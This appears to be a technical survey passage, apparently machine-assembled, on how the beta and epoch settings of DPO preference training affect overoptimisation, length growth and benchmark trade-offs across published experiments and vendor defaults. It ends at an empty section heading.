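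Thinking Machines also recommends starting with a beta of 0.1 and describes higher values as more conservative. Its guide doesn't give a number of epochs. It advises starting from a model already trained on responses like those in the preference data, and suggests light supervised fine-tuning first if the model hasn't been.

Amazon allows betas from 0.001 to 0.1. The usual default is therefore the highest value available, and a user could not reproduce the original summarisation run, which had a beta of 0.5. Users must choose the number of epochs themselves, from 1 to 100. Amazon's example code trains a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for two epochs at a beta of 0.01. (The option for beta is called `adam_beta`, which is misleading, because it has nothing to do with the Adam optimiser. Adam has its own betas, and a typical value for the first is 0.9, which the permitted range would reject.)

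Amazon's example uses a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times Hugging Face's default. It trains with LoRA, which adds small sets of weights and updates only those, leaving the original weights unchanged. Hugging Face recommends about the same rate for LoRA. Part of the spread in the table's learning rates therefore reflects how much of the model each run updates.

### Research papers since 2024

The clearest precedent for a beta of 0.05 with one epoch is the DPO baseline for Reddit summaries in *REBEL*. It used a tenth of the beta and three times the learning rate of the original DPO run on the same task. At the lower beta, the same preference requires a margin ten times as large, so DPO baselines for Reddit summaries in different papers can have very different targets.

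The paper's own method introduces one new parameter, η, and the researchers argue that this makes it, like DPO, easier to tune than PPO. When they tested four values of η on Reddit summaries, the win rate ranged from 55.5% to 70.2%, and they concluded that η needs tuning. DPO's beta may also need a search, although searching over one new parameter takes less compute than searching over several.

Zhu gives two reasons for using a beta of 0.1. The first is that 0.1 is the standard default, for which Zhu cites the original DPO paper. The second is that the rejected sentences meant much the same as the chosen ones and mainly lacked the character's style, so Zhu expected a larger beta to limit the change in style and a smaller one to risk overoptimisation. Zhu describes 0.1 as a conservative starting point, not the result of a search.

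Zhu chose a checkpoint using measures of style on held-out data, rather than training for a fixed number of epochs. Over the 270 training steps plotted in the paper, the margin stayed positive while the implicit reward of the chosen responses kept falling. Zhu kept the model from step 150 to balance the growing margin against the damage to the chosen responses. This approach needs a trustworthy validation measure, but it doesn't assume that one pass through the data is the right amount.

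Xu and colleagues carried out the most thorough search in the table, trying 60 combinations of beta, learning rate and batch size with standard DPO on an earlier 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. The best run used a beta of 0.05, but its average score across 16 benchmarks was only 0.1 points higher than that of the best run at 0.1, the usual default. This small difference is the strongest documented support for 0.05.

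The final offline run switched to a length-normalised loss with a beta of 25, which had scored higher in tests. The length normalisation follows SimPO and Tülu 3, an earlier open training recipe. On the standard scale, a beta of 25 is equivalent to 0.1 for responses of 250 tokens and 0.05 for responses of 500. The regularisation was therefore about as strong as in many standard runs, despite the much larger beta.

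Xu and colleagues chose a beta of 25 through a search on the earlier 8B model, then applied it to the new 70B model. For online DPO on the 8B model, they kept beta at the conventional 0.1 and searched only over learning rates. Even in this well-documented project, only some values of beta came from a search.

### Reasons for 0.05 and one epoch

It is well documented that a beta of 0.1 is carried over from earlier work. Zhu cites the original paper for it, and Hugging Face's default is the same, although the documentation does not say that the default comes from the paper. We can only infer that 0.05 was also carried over. It may come from the film-review experiment or from the RLHF work of Stiennon and colleagues, who used a KL coefficient of 0.05 in their main runs on Reddit summaries, the same task as in *REBEL*. The RLHF work is the closer match, but it would be a poor justification because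 a KL coefficient from RLHF does not carry over directly to DPO.

Training for one epoch may be a habit carried over from reward models, which use the same loss and can overfit after a single pass. Rafailov and colleagues did not treat it as a rule in the original DPO paper. For the film reviews, they trained PPO's reward model for three epochs and kept the version that was most accurate on held-out pairs.

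Limited compute is another plausible reason for stopping at one epoch, especially in online training. During one epoch of online DPO, the 8B Apertus model generated 12 responses to each of 242,688 prompts, or about 2.9 million responses. Xu and colleagues sampled only eight responses per prompt with the 70B model because of the compute that generation requires. This may also be why they trained for only one epoch, but that is a guess. Offline DPO generates no responses, so a second epoch takes less compute than it does online. It still doubles the training time, which is a substantial addition when comparing dozens of settings.

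The remaining argument for a beta of 0.05 is that it is low enough to let the policy change but high enough to avoid the failures that occur at much smaller values. The very large margins that a beta of 0.005 requires give this argument some support.

But this argument supports a range of beta values, not 0.05 in particular. In the Apertus search, the best run at 0.01 scored within 0.2 points of the winner, and Amazon's example also uses 0.01. A beta of 0.05 with one epoch is still a convenient starting point for studying overoptimisation, because a researcher can lower beta or add epochs from there and see when quality starts to fall. This is a much weaker reason to train a finished model with those settings.

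### Why common settings may not be good ones

The sources that use 0.1 are not independent. Zhu took the value from the original paper, and the software defaults probably have the same origin. Several entries may therefore rest on one value that the original authors hardly tuned. Researchers also tend to publish the settings of their successful runs, so a survey cannot show how often the same settings failed.

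Runs with the same number of epochs can differ greatly in their number of training steps. One epoch took 1,921 steps in the final offline Apertus run, but only 948 steps for the 8B model and 474 for the 70B model in the online runs. In online training, the policy generates new responses each time a prompt is used, so a second epoch would repeat the prompts but not the pairs. In offline DPO, a second epoch repeats both, which gives the policy another opportunity to fit the same labelling errors.

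The preference pairs differ just as much between datasets, so one beta need not suit them all. For the final offline run, Xu and colleagues collected responses from 24 models of widely varying ability and paired the response that a judge model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chosen responses averaged 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13. In Zhu's pairs, the two responses differed mainly in style, and in many of the Reddit pairs they were close enough for labellers to disagree.

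A setting that works well on one model can also fail on a larger one from the same family. Xu and colleagues tried the 8B model's best online settings, a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000005, on an earlier 70B model. The 70B model's average response shrank from 280 to 160 tokens, and its coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. A learning rate of 0.000002 with a beta of 0.25 or 0.35 avoided these drops, but because both settings changed, it's unclear which was responsible. For the final 70B run, they returned to a beta of 0.1, used half the 8B model's learning rate, and did a round of offline DPO first.

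## Experiments that vary beta within one epoch

Published settings don't show how a different beta would have performed, so researchers train the same model on the same pairs several times and change only beta. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

The task was again to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers used open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and first gave them supervised fine-tuning on the same task. They then trained each size for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs with every combination of seven betas and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), for 63 runs in total. SLiC's loss falls linearly as the margin grows until it reaches zero, then stays there. Every run used a learning rate of 0.0000005 and a batch size of 128, so an epoch took about 719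 steps. The optimiser was RMSProp, which largely removes beta's effect on the size of the updates. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones.

### Win rate against KL divergence

For all three losses, beta strongly affected how far the policy had moved from the reference model by the end of the epoch. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell, which gives a hump-shaped curve. Gao and colleagues had found the same shape for PPO with a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's formula to their own results, with the win rate in place of the gold score:

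R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

The formula, whose constants a and b are fitted, peaks where log d equals a/b − 1. Whatever the constants, a policy reaches 85% of the maximum value at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence and 61% at four times the peak's KL divergence. Going too far therefore lowers the value more than stopping short by the same factor. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula, so the results are good evidence that the value rises and then falls, but not for this exact formula.

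The researchers also tested the policies at several points during the epoch. The weakly regularised runs mostly did best after about 25% of the data, and then got worse as the KL divergence continued to grow. A quarter of the data is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 steps, and the learning rate was still rising to its full value during the first 150. For these runs, one epoch was already too long. (In one appendix caption the researchers write that the decline was clearest "under a low KL budget", which contradicts their main text and is probably a slip.)

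In a smaller check, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters produced similar curves when trained on Anthropic's dialogue dataset with DPO and with SLiC. So the hump is not specific to Pythia models or Reddit summaries.

### Model size and the choice of loss

With the same betas, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models, won fewer comparisons and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation. This suggests that small models need a larger beta, but the Apertus team had the opposite experience. Settings that worked on their 8B model damaged the 70B model, so model size alone is not enough to decide which way to adjust beta.

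IPO resisted overoptimisation better than DPO and SLiC, and with the 6.9B model it showed little or none. It also moved less far from the reference model at the same beta. IPO, unlike DPO, pulls the margin back once it exceeds a target. (In the form these researchers used, the target at a beta of 0.05 is 20, twice that in IPO's usual notation.)

SLiC also stops increasing the margin at 20 but doesn't pull larger margins back, and it performed much like DPO. Pulling the margin back may therefore matter more than where the increase stops, although the researchers did not test the two separately. IPO's policies may also have held up partly because they never reached the KL divergences at which the others got worse.

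### Loss and ranking accuracy as guides to quality

The loss and ranking accuracy (the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward) are poor guides for choosing beta. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak correlation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss predicted win rate no better. Kruzhilov also found that two policies at very different distances from the reference model can have nearly the same loss. To tell whether beta is too low, a researcher therefore has to generate responses and have them judged.

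A falling probability for the chosen responses is not a reliable warning either. The reference model has usually learned from responses like the chosen ones, so their average log-ratio is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), the negative of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, and it has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. When the researchers plotted win rate against the size of this fall, they found another hump, with the best summaries at an intermediate fall.

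They also examined how much the policies relied on length, which is an easy pattern to learn because people tend to prefer longer responses. They used a linear regression to predict the log-ratio of each policy's own responses from their length. Length explained more of the variation in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more in policies that had stayed close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a policy learns the simplest patterns first when it has little capacity or is held close to the reference model. If so, a large beta has the drawback of making the policy rely more on simple patterns such as length. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8B model's training changed the curve but did not prevent overoptimisation.

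### Beta and the learning rate

Because the learning rate was the same in every Pythia run, those results don't show whether the best beta depends on it. Xu and colleagues varied both in the searches behind the Apertus 1.5 models. Their most informative search used length-normalised DPO on the earlier 8B model, with batches of 128 pairs. The model averaged 47.8 across 16 benchmarks before DPO, and the table gives its average afterwards:

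| Learning rate (millionths) | Beta 0.5 | Beta 2.5 | Beta 5 | Beta 25 | Beta 50 | Beta 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48.0 | 47.8 | No gain | 47.8 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 49.4 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| 0.5 | No gain | No gain | 50.4 | 52.9 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| 1 | No gain | No gain | No gain | 53.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 |

(For 250-token responses, these betas are equivalent to 0.002, 0.01, 0.02, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in standard DPO. Dashes mark combinations without a reported score.)

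At the lowest learning rate, the model hardly changed. At the other rates, the average peaked at a middle beta, which was 5 at a learning rate of 0.0000001 and 25 at the two higher rates. A higher learning rate therefore needed a larger beta. Setting beta too low could erase the whole improvement, whereas setting it too high lost only part of it.

For standard DPO, the ten best of the 60 runs all averaged between 51.4 and 51.9. Five had a beta of 0.05, four had 0.1 and one had 0.01. None had a beta of 0.5 or 1, the two largest values in the search. Nine of the ten had a learning rate of 0.0000005 or 0.000001. The top-ten run with a beta of 0.01 used the largest batches, 512 pairs, so it took a quarter as many steps per pass as a run with batches of 128. Fewer steps may have prevented the failures seen at low betas in the length-normalised search.

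### Gains on some benchmarks and losses on others

The nearly equal averages hide large differences. Three of the ten best standard runs differ only in beta, with a learning rate of 0.0000005 and batches of 512:

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.05 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat, scored by a judge model) | 5.1 | 32.5 | 37.7 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.6 | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.5 |
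| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 60.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 56.7 |
| Multi-IF (the same over several turns) | 59.7 | 58.7 | 56.3 | 50.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 54.1 | 55.5 | 55.1 | 50.7 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 78.5 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 70.5 |
| Average of all 16 | 47.8 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 51.7 |

As beta fell, chat and school mathematics improved while instruction following got worse. Reasoning dropped at 0.01 but not at 0.05. The best beta in this range depends on which of these abilities matters most, and a difference of 0.1 points in the average is very little help in choosing it.

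The same trade-off is sharper in the length-normalised runs. At a learning rate of 0.0000001, as beta was lowered from 100 to 0.5, the AlpacaEval score rose with each reduction, from 9.0 to 42.9, while the BBH score fell from 54.4 to 40.9. The highest AlpacaEval score in that search, 44.1, came from a run with a beta of 5 and a learning rate of 0.0000005. That run's BBH score was 32.5, more than 20 points lower than before DPO.

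A judge's win rate on chat can thus keep rising while other abilities collapse. The Pythia experiments measured win rate only on the kind of task the models had trained on, so they could not detect such losses. For a general assistant, the best beta for overall performance may be higher than the best beta for win rate.

#### Online runs

The online experiments in the Apertus project give less information about beta. Xu and colleagues searched learning rates for the 8B model at a single beta. The best rate, 0.000005, raised the average by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 at 0.000001 and 3.2 at 0.00001. Because of a bug, the responses in these runs came from the initial policy instead of the current one, so the runs weren't truly online.

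They also compared four complete recipes on another 8B checkpoint, which averaged 51.4 on their development benchmarks. Offline DPO raised the average to 54.0, online DPO to 54.6, offline followed by online DPO to 55.4, and a mixture of offline and online pairs to 55.5. The offline run used the length-normalised loss with a beta of 25, and the online runs used a beta of 0.1 and a higher learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one setting.

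With the 70B model, only two of the online runs had the same learning rate. Their betas were 0.25 and 0.35, and their averages were 49.1 and 48.9, too close to rank. The run that damaged coding and mathematics had a beta of 0.1 and a higher learning rate. It scored highest of the three on chat and on following the project's charter of values, so choosing by chat score would again have selected the wrong run.

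### Format failures at low and high beta

Some tasks require output in an exact format, which makes failures easy to count. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained small Qwen2.5 models to adjust a loudspeaker's sound. Given a request such as "make it warmer", the model must output two numbers in square brackets, which set the position of a two-dimensional equaliser control. The researchers used about 90,000 user reactions to estimate how much people liked each position for each request, and built preference pairs from these estimates.

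They compared DPO with GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method that gave malformed outputs the lowest reward. The table shows how often each model produced valid coordinates for requests about vocal clarity, a subject absent from the training data:

| Beta | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
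| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

Stylianou and colleagues conclude that a low beta lets the policy drift away from the valid format, because nothing penalises malformed outputs that are missing from the pairs. The run with beta at zero cannot support this explanation. At that setting, the DPO loss is log 2 whatever the policy does, so the gradient is zero. Unless the training software treats zero as a special case, the 0% is the score of the model before DPO training.

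An untrained model could well score 0% with the minimal prompt that the trained models received. The researchers gave the untrained models a more detailed prompt, with example positions for common descriptions, and these models produced valid coordinates 54% of the time at 0.5B and 100% at 1.5B. Testing the untrained models with the minimal prompt would show whether they score 0%.

A large beta keeps the trained model close to the reference model, which helps only if the reference model already does what the task requires. If the models started out unable to produce the format, DPO had to teach it, and a large beta would have made that harder. This would explain why the 1.5B model produced valid coordinates 69% of the time at a beta of 0.5 but only 10% of the time at 1. The researchers also ran DPO at a beta of 1 on five 1.5B models that had already learned the format through GRPO. Four of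 them then produced valid coordinates every time, and the fifth did so 78% of the time.

The 0.5B results still suggest that a low beta can damage the format, since the success rate fell from 98% to 47% as beta fell from 1 to 0.1. But the average quality of the valid outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.31 at a beta of 1 to 0.41 at 0.5 and 0.66 at 0.1. These averages are the study's average scores divided by the success rates, since the study counts a malformed output as 0. The requests that still produced valid outputs at 0.1 may have been easier, so the true improvement could be smaller.

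These runs may also have gone well beyond one epoch. Training lasted up to 1,000 steps of 12 pairs each, or 12,000 pairs in total. At 20 pairs per prompt, that would be one epoch only if there were 600 training prompts. The user data contain about 3,000 reactions per prompt, which implies roughly 30 prompts before the researchers added paraphrases. The format failures could therefore be due as much to repeated training on the same pairs as to a low beta.

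### Pair quality and the best beta

The best beta also depends on how different the two responses in each pair are. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this before designing a method that adjusts beta during training. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch on three versions of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The "low gap" version kept the original pairs, in which the two responses are often similar in quality. For the "high gap" version, they replaced every rejected response with one from a fine-tuned Pythia model. A third version mixed the two equally.

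On the low-gap data, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4B model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap data, a larger beta generally improved the win rate. The pattern was less regular on the mixed data. Wu and colleagues explain that similar responses carry detailed information, which justifies larger changes to the policy, whereas a low beta leads to overfitting when the responses are easy to distinguish.

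Pan and colleagues derived a formula that gives a more exact reason. It takes the ratio of how common a response is among the chosen responses to how common it is among the rejected ones, and raises that ratio to the power 1/beta. When the ratio is 10 instead of 2, beta has to be about 3.3 times as large to produce the same change in probability. Pairs that are further apart should have larger ratios, and so should need a larger beta.

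However, the experiment changed the source of the responses as well as the size of the gap. In the high-gap data, every rejected response came from a Pythia model, as did the policies being trained. Training would have pushed these policies away from their own usual way of writing, which could be harmful at a low beta even if the gap in quality were small. Varying the gap while keeping the source of the responses the same would separate these two explanations.

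The finding is more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower beta than for choosing its value. In the final offline Apertus run, the chosen and rejected responses had scores almost as far apart as the judge's scale allowed. If the standard search used similar pairs, a rule that wide gaps need large betas would have favoured a beta of 0.5 or 1, but neither value appeared among the ten best runs.

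### Fixed learning rates, single runs and high betas

Most of these experiments held the learning rate fixed while changing beta. With RMSProp or Adam, this is a fair test of beta's effect on the target. But a sweep at one learning rate finds the best beta only for that rate, so a default beta is of little use without its learning rate. In the length-normalised Apertus search, a beta of 5 was best at one learning rate. At a rate ten times higher, it was either worse than no DPO or no better.

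Hardly any of the experiments repeated a run with a different random seed. Rafailov and colleagues say they used their compute to cover more settings instead. With 256 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, before counting variation between training runs. The hump appears across several model sizes and losses, so it doesn't depend on a single run, but its exact peak could easily shift. Xu and colleagues also report no repeats, and when the best of 60 runs is selected, part of its lead is usually luck. Stylianou and colleagues tried four more seeds for their best combination of GRPO and DPO, with scores from 0.56 to 0.60, but they did not repeat the sweep over beta.

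*Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the one study that recommends a beta of 0.05 outright, but its small sweep settles little. Fan, Sun and colleagues trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite intensive care nursing notes in clear, professional language. They tested betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 by comparing the perplexity of the rewritten notes, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but it does not show whether a note is accurate.

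The average perplexity was 14.20 at a beta of 0.01, 13.98 at 0.05 and 14.12 at 0.1. The largest difference between these averages is 0.22, while perplexity varied from note to note with a standard deviation of about 2.9. Fan and colleagues call 0.05 a robust optimum because only that run differed significantly from a model given supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples. Its p-value was 0.012, against a corrected threshold of 0.0167, and the other two runs had p-values of 0.035 and 0.042. But they did not test the betas against each other, and one run can pass a threshold that another narrowly misses even when the two do not reliably differ.

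It is also unclear which beta produced the study's main results. The training description says the main model used a beta of 0.1, but its reported perplexity and standard deviation are identical to those of the run at 0.05. The researchers note that three values give only a limited picture. Their results are compatible both with 0.05 being best and with no real difference between 0.01 and 0.1.

Very high betas also gave worse results, usually because the policy changed too little, which is a milder failure. In the length-normalised Apertus runs, a beta of 100 still improved the average by 3.2 points at the highest learning rate, where every beta of 5 or less brought no gain. This matches the shape of the curve that Rafailov and colleagues fitted to the Pythia results. Starting with a beta that is somewhat too high is therefore safer when avoiding a bad result matters more than getting the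 best possible score. The main exception is a model that cannot yet do the task, as may have been the case in the equaliser study, because a high beta then keeps it close to a starting point that doesn't work.

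## Experiments that train DPO for several epochs

Most of the sweeps over beta stopped after about one pass through the data, so they can't show how a longer run compares with a lower beta. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) both lowered beta and added epochs to see how badly DPO would overoptimise. They treat a beta of 0.05 and one epoch as the standard setup for DPO, citing *REBEL* among other papers.

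### Beta and epochs varied together

The task was again to summarise Reddit posts. Huang and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and trained it on about 92,900 preference pairs, in batches of 64 and with a learning rate of 0.000001. One epoch took about 1,450 steps. GPT-4o then compared each final model's summaries of 512 posts with the human-written ones. The table gives the average win rate over three random seeds, with its standard error, for DPO and for χPO, the researchers' own variant, which penalises large rises in a response's probability more heavily:

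| Beta | Epochs | DPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

Training for four epochs instead of one at a beta of 0.05 lowered DPO's win rate by 17.8 percentage points. Cutting beta to 0.005 while still training for one epoch lowered it by 41.1 points. Making both changes lowered it by 55.3 points, to 0.5%, or about eight wins in 1,536 comparisons.

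The two separate falls add up to 58.9 points, more than DPO's starting win rate, so percentage points are a poor measure of how the changes combine. The odds of winning (wins divided by losses) have no such limit in practice. Measured this way, longer training did far more damage when the regularisation was weak. Training for four epochs instead of one halved DPO's odds at a beta of 0.05 and cut them about 34-fold at 0.005. The second figure depends on a handful of wins, but even a final win rate of 1% would have meant a 17-fold cut.

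The fall after two epochs at a beta of 0.05 is less certain than the fall after four. The two-epoch fall is 5.5 points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference, and each average comes from only three runs.

A beta of 0.005 is also extreme for summaries this short, because the policy can reach the margins that this beta requires only by pushing the probability of the rejected response close to zero. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about smaller reductions in beta, such as to 0.01, which did almost as well as 0.05 in the Apertus search.

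#### Repeated pairs and extra steps

Huang and colleagues also measured win rates every 250 steps during two-epoch runs. DPO's win rate peaked at around half an epoch, with large differences between seeds, and then declined. The decline began before any pair was repeated, so repetition can't be the only cause.

Adding epochs both repeats the same pairs and increases the number of optimisation steps. Training on four times as many pairs for a single epoch would show how much of the loss in performance comes from the extra steps alone. Gao and colleagues made such a comparison for reward models, but the DPO experiment did not include one.

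These runs used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run. If the rate falls to zero at the end, a four-epoch run's rate is still about 85% of its peak after one epoch, whereas a one-epoch run's has reached zero. Stopping a longer run after one epoch will therefore produce a different model from a run planned for one epoch.

The size of the fall may be specific to this setup. Rafailov and colleagues found that their 1B model was the most prone to overoptimisation, and one epoch here had twice as many steps as theirs, at twice the learning rate. The fall over four epochs might be smaller with a larger model, fewer steps per epoch or a lower learning rate.

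#### The comparison with χPO

χPO and DPO performed about equally at the standard setting, where the gap of 0.7 points is well within the error. After four epochs χPO was 10 points ahead, and at a beta of 0.005 it stayed above 50% throughout. The same pairs, model and number of epochs thus gave very different results with a different loss, which means that the data alone did not cause DPO's collapse.

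The comparison favours χPO in two ways. At the same beta, χPO regularises more strongly than DPO, keeping the policy much closer to the reference model. A DPO run with a beta of 0.1 or 0.5 might have held up better, but the experiment didn't include one. Huang and colleagues also chose two extra χPO parameters from a grid of four combinations, and at a beta of 0.05 they used a different combination for each number of epochs. If they chose by win rate on the test posts, picking the best of four equally good settings would typically add about one standard error, or one to two points, which is too little to explain the larger gaps.

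### Larger models and the choice of checkpoint

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found a similar rise and fall in larger and more recent models. They trained four models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, using DPO on UltraFeedback at a beta of 0.1. After each epoch, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the policy's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts against those of the model before DPO. Every model's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped substantially.

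The peak came later than in the Reddit experiment, although the learning rate was ten times as high. These runs trained LoRA weights, which usually need a higher rate, and used twice the beta. Each curve comes from one seed, and its error bands show only the variation between prompts. But the curves have the same shape on all four models, so a chance result is unlikely.

Barla and colleagues found that stopping training at the lowest held-out loss, as is usual in machine learning, did not give the best checkpoint. Higher held-out losses went with better win rates.

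The form of the DPO loss is a likely reason. Suppose a policy ranks 80% of held-out pairs correctly. If beta times the margin is 1 for those pairs and −1 for the others, the average loss is 0.51. If further training stretches these values to 5 and −5, the policy still ranks the same pairs correctly, but the loss rises to 1.01 because confident mistakes incur a large loss. The policy's responses may still be improving, as happened in Ouyang and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning.

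Early stopping by win rate is practical, at least with a local judge model. Barla and colleagues rule out early stopping on the grounds that nobody can monitor response quality during training, but they judged a checkpoint after every epoch. For an 8B model, generating and judging the responses took about 30 minutes on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours to train for an epoch. This requires a separate set of prompts, because choosing the best of several checkpoints on the final test set inflates the result. The judge's biases also affect which checkpoint is chosen.

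Their own method, PEPO, combines several models trained on separate parts of the data. Its win rate levelled off instead of falling once the ensemble was large enough. However, each model in an ensemble of three sees only a third of the pairs, so it takes a third as many steps per epoch. Part of PEPO's stability over a given number of epochs may therefore come from fewer updates per model.

### Growing length during long runs

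Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, had already investigated why DPO stops improving so early. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data for two epochs at a beta of 0.1, and had GPT-4 judge checkpoints during training. The win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch. At the original code's default batch size of 64, that is at most about 270 steps, and the learning rate is still warming up for the first 150.

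By that point, the policy's answers were almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. The win rate did not improve over the rest of the two epochs, while the length and the KL divergence kept growing. The original DPO paper had reported the same early peak on this dataset without explaining it.

The training data only slightly favour longer responses, with chosen responses averaging 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The policy's own answers were much longer than either. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between the implicit reward and length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the policy's answers. The bias towards length therefore appeared mainly on responses outside the dataset, where the DPO loss never corrects it.

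#### What a length penalty changed

Park and colleagues then subtracted a fixed amount α from the reward for every token. Carrying this through the DPO derivation adds one term to the loss:

L = −log σ(βm + α(length of chosen − length of rejected))

The new term gives less weight to pairs in which the chosen response is longer and more weight to those in which it is shorter. With an α of 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5 if its chosen response is 50 tokens longer, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

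With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily through both epochs and the answers grew little. The final model had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with about half the response length and less than 40% of the KL divergence. (The description of this run gives α as 0.1, ten times the largest value in the other dialogue experiments. At 0.1, the starting weights in the example would be 0.007 and 0.993, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

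Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to favour, and then fails to learn subtler features of quality. If so, part of the early gain in win rate reflects only longer answers. The flat win rate afterwards may also hide a decline in quality, since GPT-4's bias towards length should have raised the win rate as answers grew longer if their quality had stayed the same.

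Their shorter comparisons, at betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, support the same conclusion. Smaller betas produced longer answers. Some penalised runs with a small beta matched the length of ordinary runs at 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20 points higher on dialogue and nearly 15 points higher on Reddit summaries. They had also moved further from the reference model in KL divergence. A large KL divergence is thus compatible with good answers if the divergence doesn't come from added length. When runs were not matched for length, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on dialogue and lowered it slightly on summaries, but neither change was significant.

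#### Longer and worse explanations of mistakes

Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller experiment in *LOOKALIKE*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write plausible wrong answers for school mathematics tests and to describe the mistakes that would lead a pupil to them. The dataset had 1,434 questions, and beta was 0.5.

In one question, 3/7 of a group of students are boys, and the pupil must find the ratio of boys to girls. The model had to explain the wrong answer 3:10. After one epoch of DPO, it wrote a ten-word explanation, "Includes the denominator when converting a fraction to a ratio". After two epochs, its explanation had 17 words and was hard to follow. After three, the explanation had 40 words and described two misconceptions, the first of which would lead to 3:7, not 3:10.

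Parikh and colleagues say that this happened generally, but they illustrate it with only this question and give no scores by epoch. They also tried alternating DPO with supervised fine-tuning, either after every batch or after every epoch. With their own preference pairs, alternating after every batch raised the share of explanations that a judge model accepted from 49.3% to 57.2%. Alternating after every epoch raised the share of exactly matching wrong answers from 48.0% to 51.6%. Even without alternation, DPO scored about three points above supervised fine-tuning on both tasks, so it still helped despite the decline.

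Alternation also replaces half the DPO updates with supervised ones, so the improvement could come from the human-written examples, from less DPO, or from both. The method generates new rejected responses before each epoch, so later epochs don't just repeat the same pairs.

### Cases where three epochs did better than one

Longer training does not always hurt. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) used DPO to teach models to avoid a topic named in their instructions. For example, a chatbot that advises on British universities might be told not to discuss American ones. The title refers to the problem that telling a model to avoid a topic can make it more likely to mention it.

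They generated 162,000 conversations in which the chatbot's last reply included a forbidden topic, then had a model rewrite that reply without it. They used the rewrite as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. They set beta to 0.5 to keep the model's other behaviour unchanged. Success at avoiding the topic rose from 80.2% after one epoch to 82.8% after three.

The improvement is small. In the paper's main results, the rates at which models mention the topic have standard errors of about one point. If the figures for different numbers of epochs are equally precise, the gain is about twice its standard error. Castricato and colleagues still trained their final models for one epoch. Those models scored about as well on general benchmarks as they had before DPO, but this doesn't show whether two more epochs would have damaged anything else.

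*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) is a second counterexample. It sorts the loss changes in more than ten DPO variants into seven types, tests which ones help, and combines the useful ones. The resulting method normalises by length, mixes the reference model with a fixed target margin, and adjusts the strength of the preference signal for each prompt. It worked best when trained for three epochs. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 22.9% to 51.7%. The correction makes longer answers an unlikely explanation for the gain.

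### Whether regularisation, the task or the loss explains the difference

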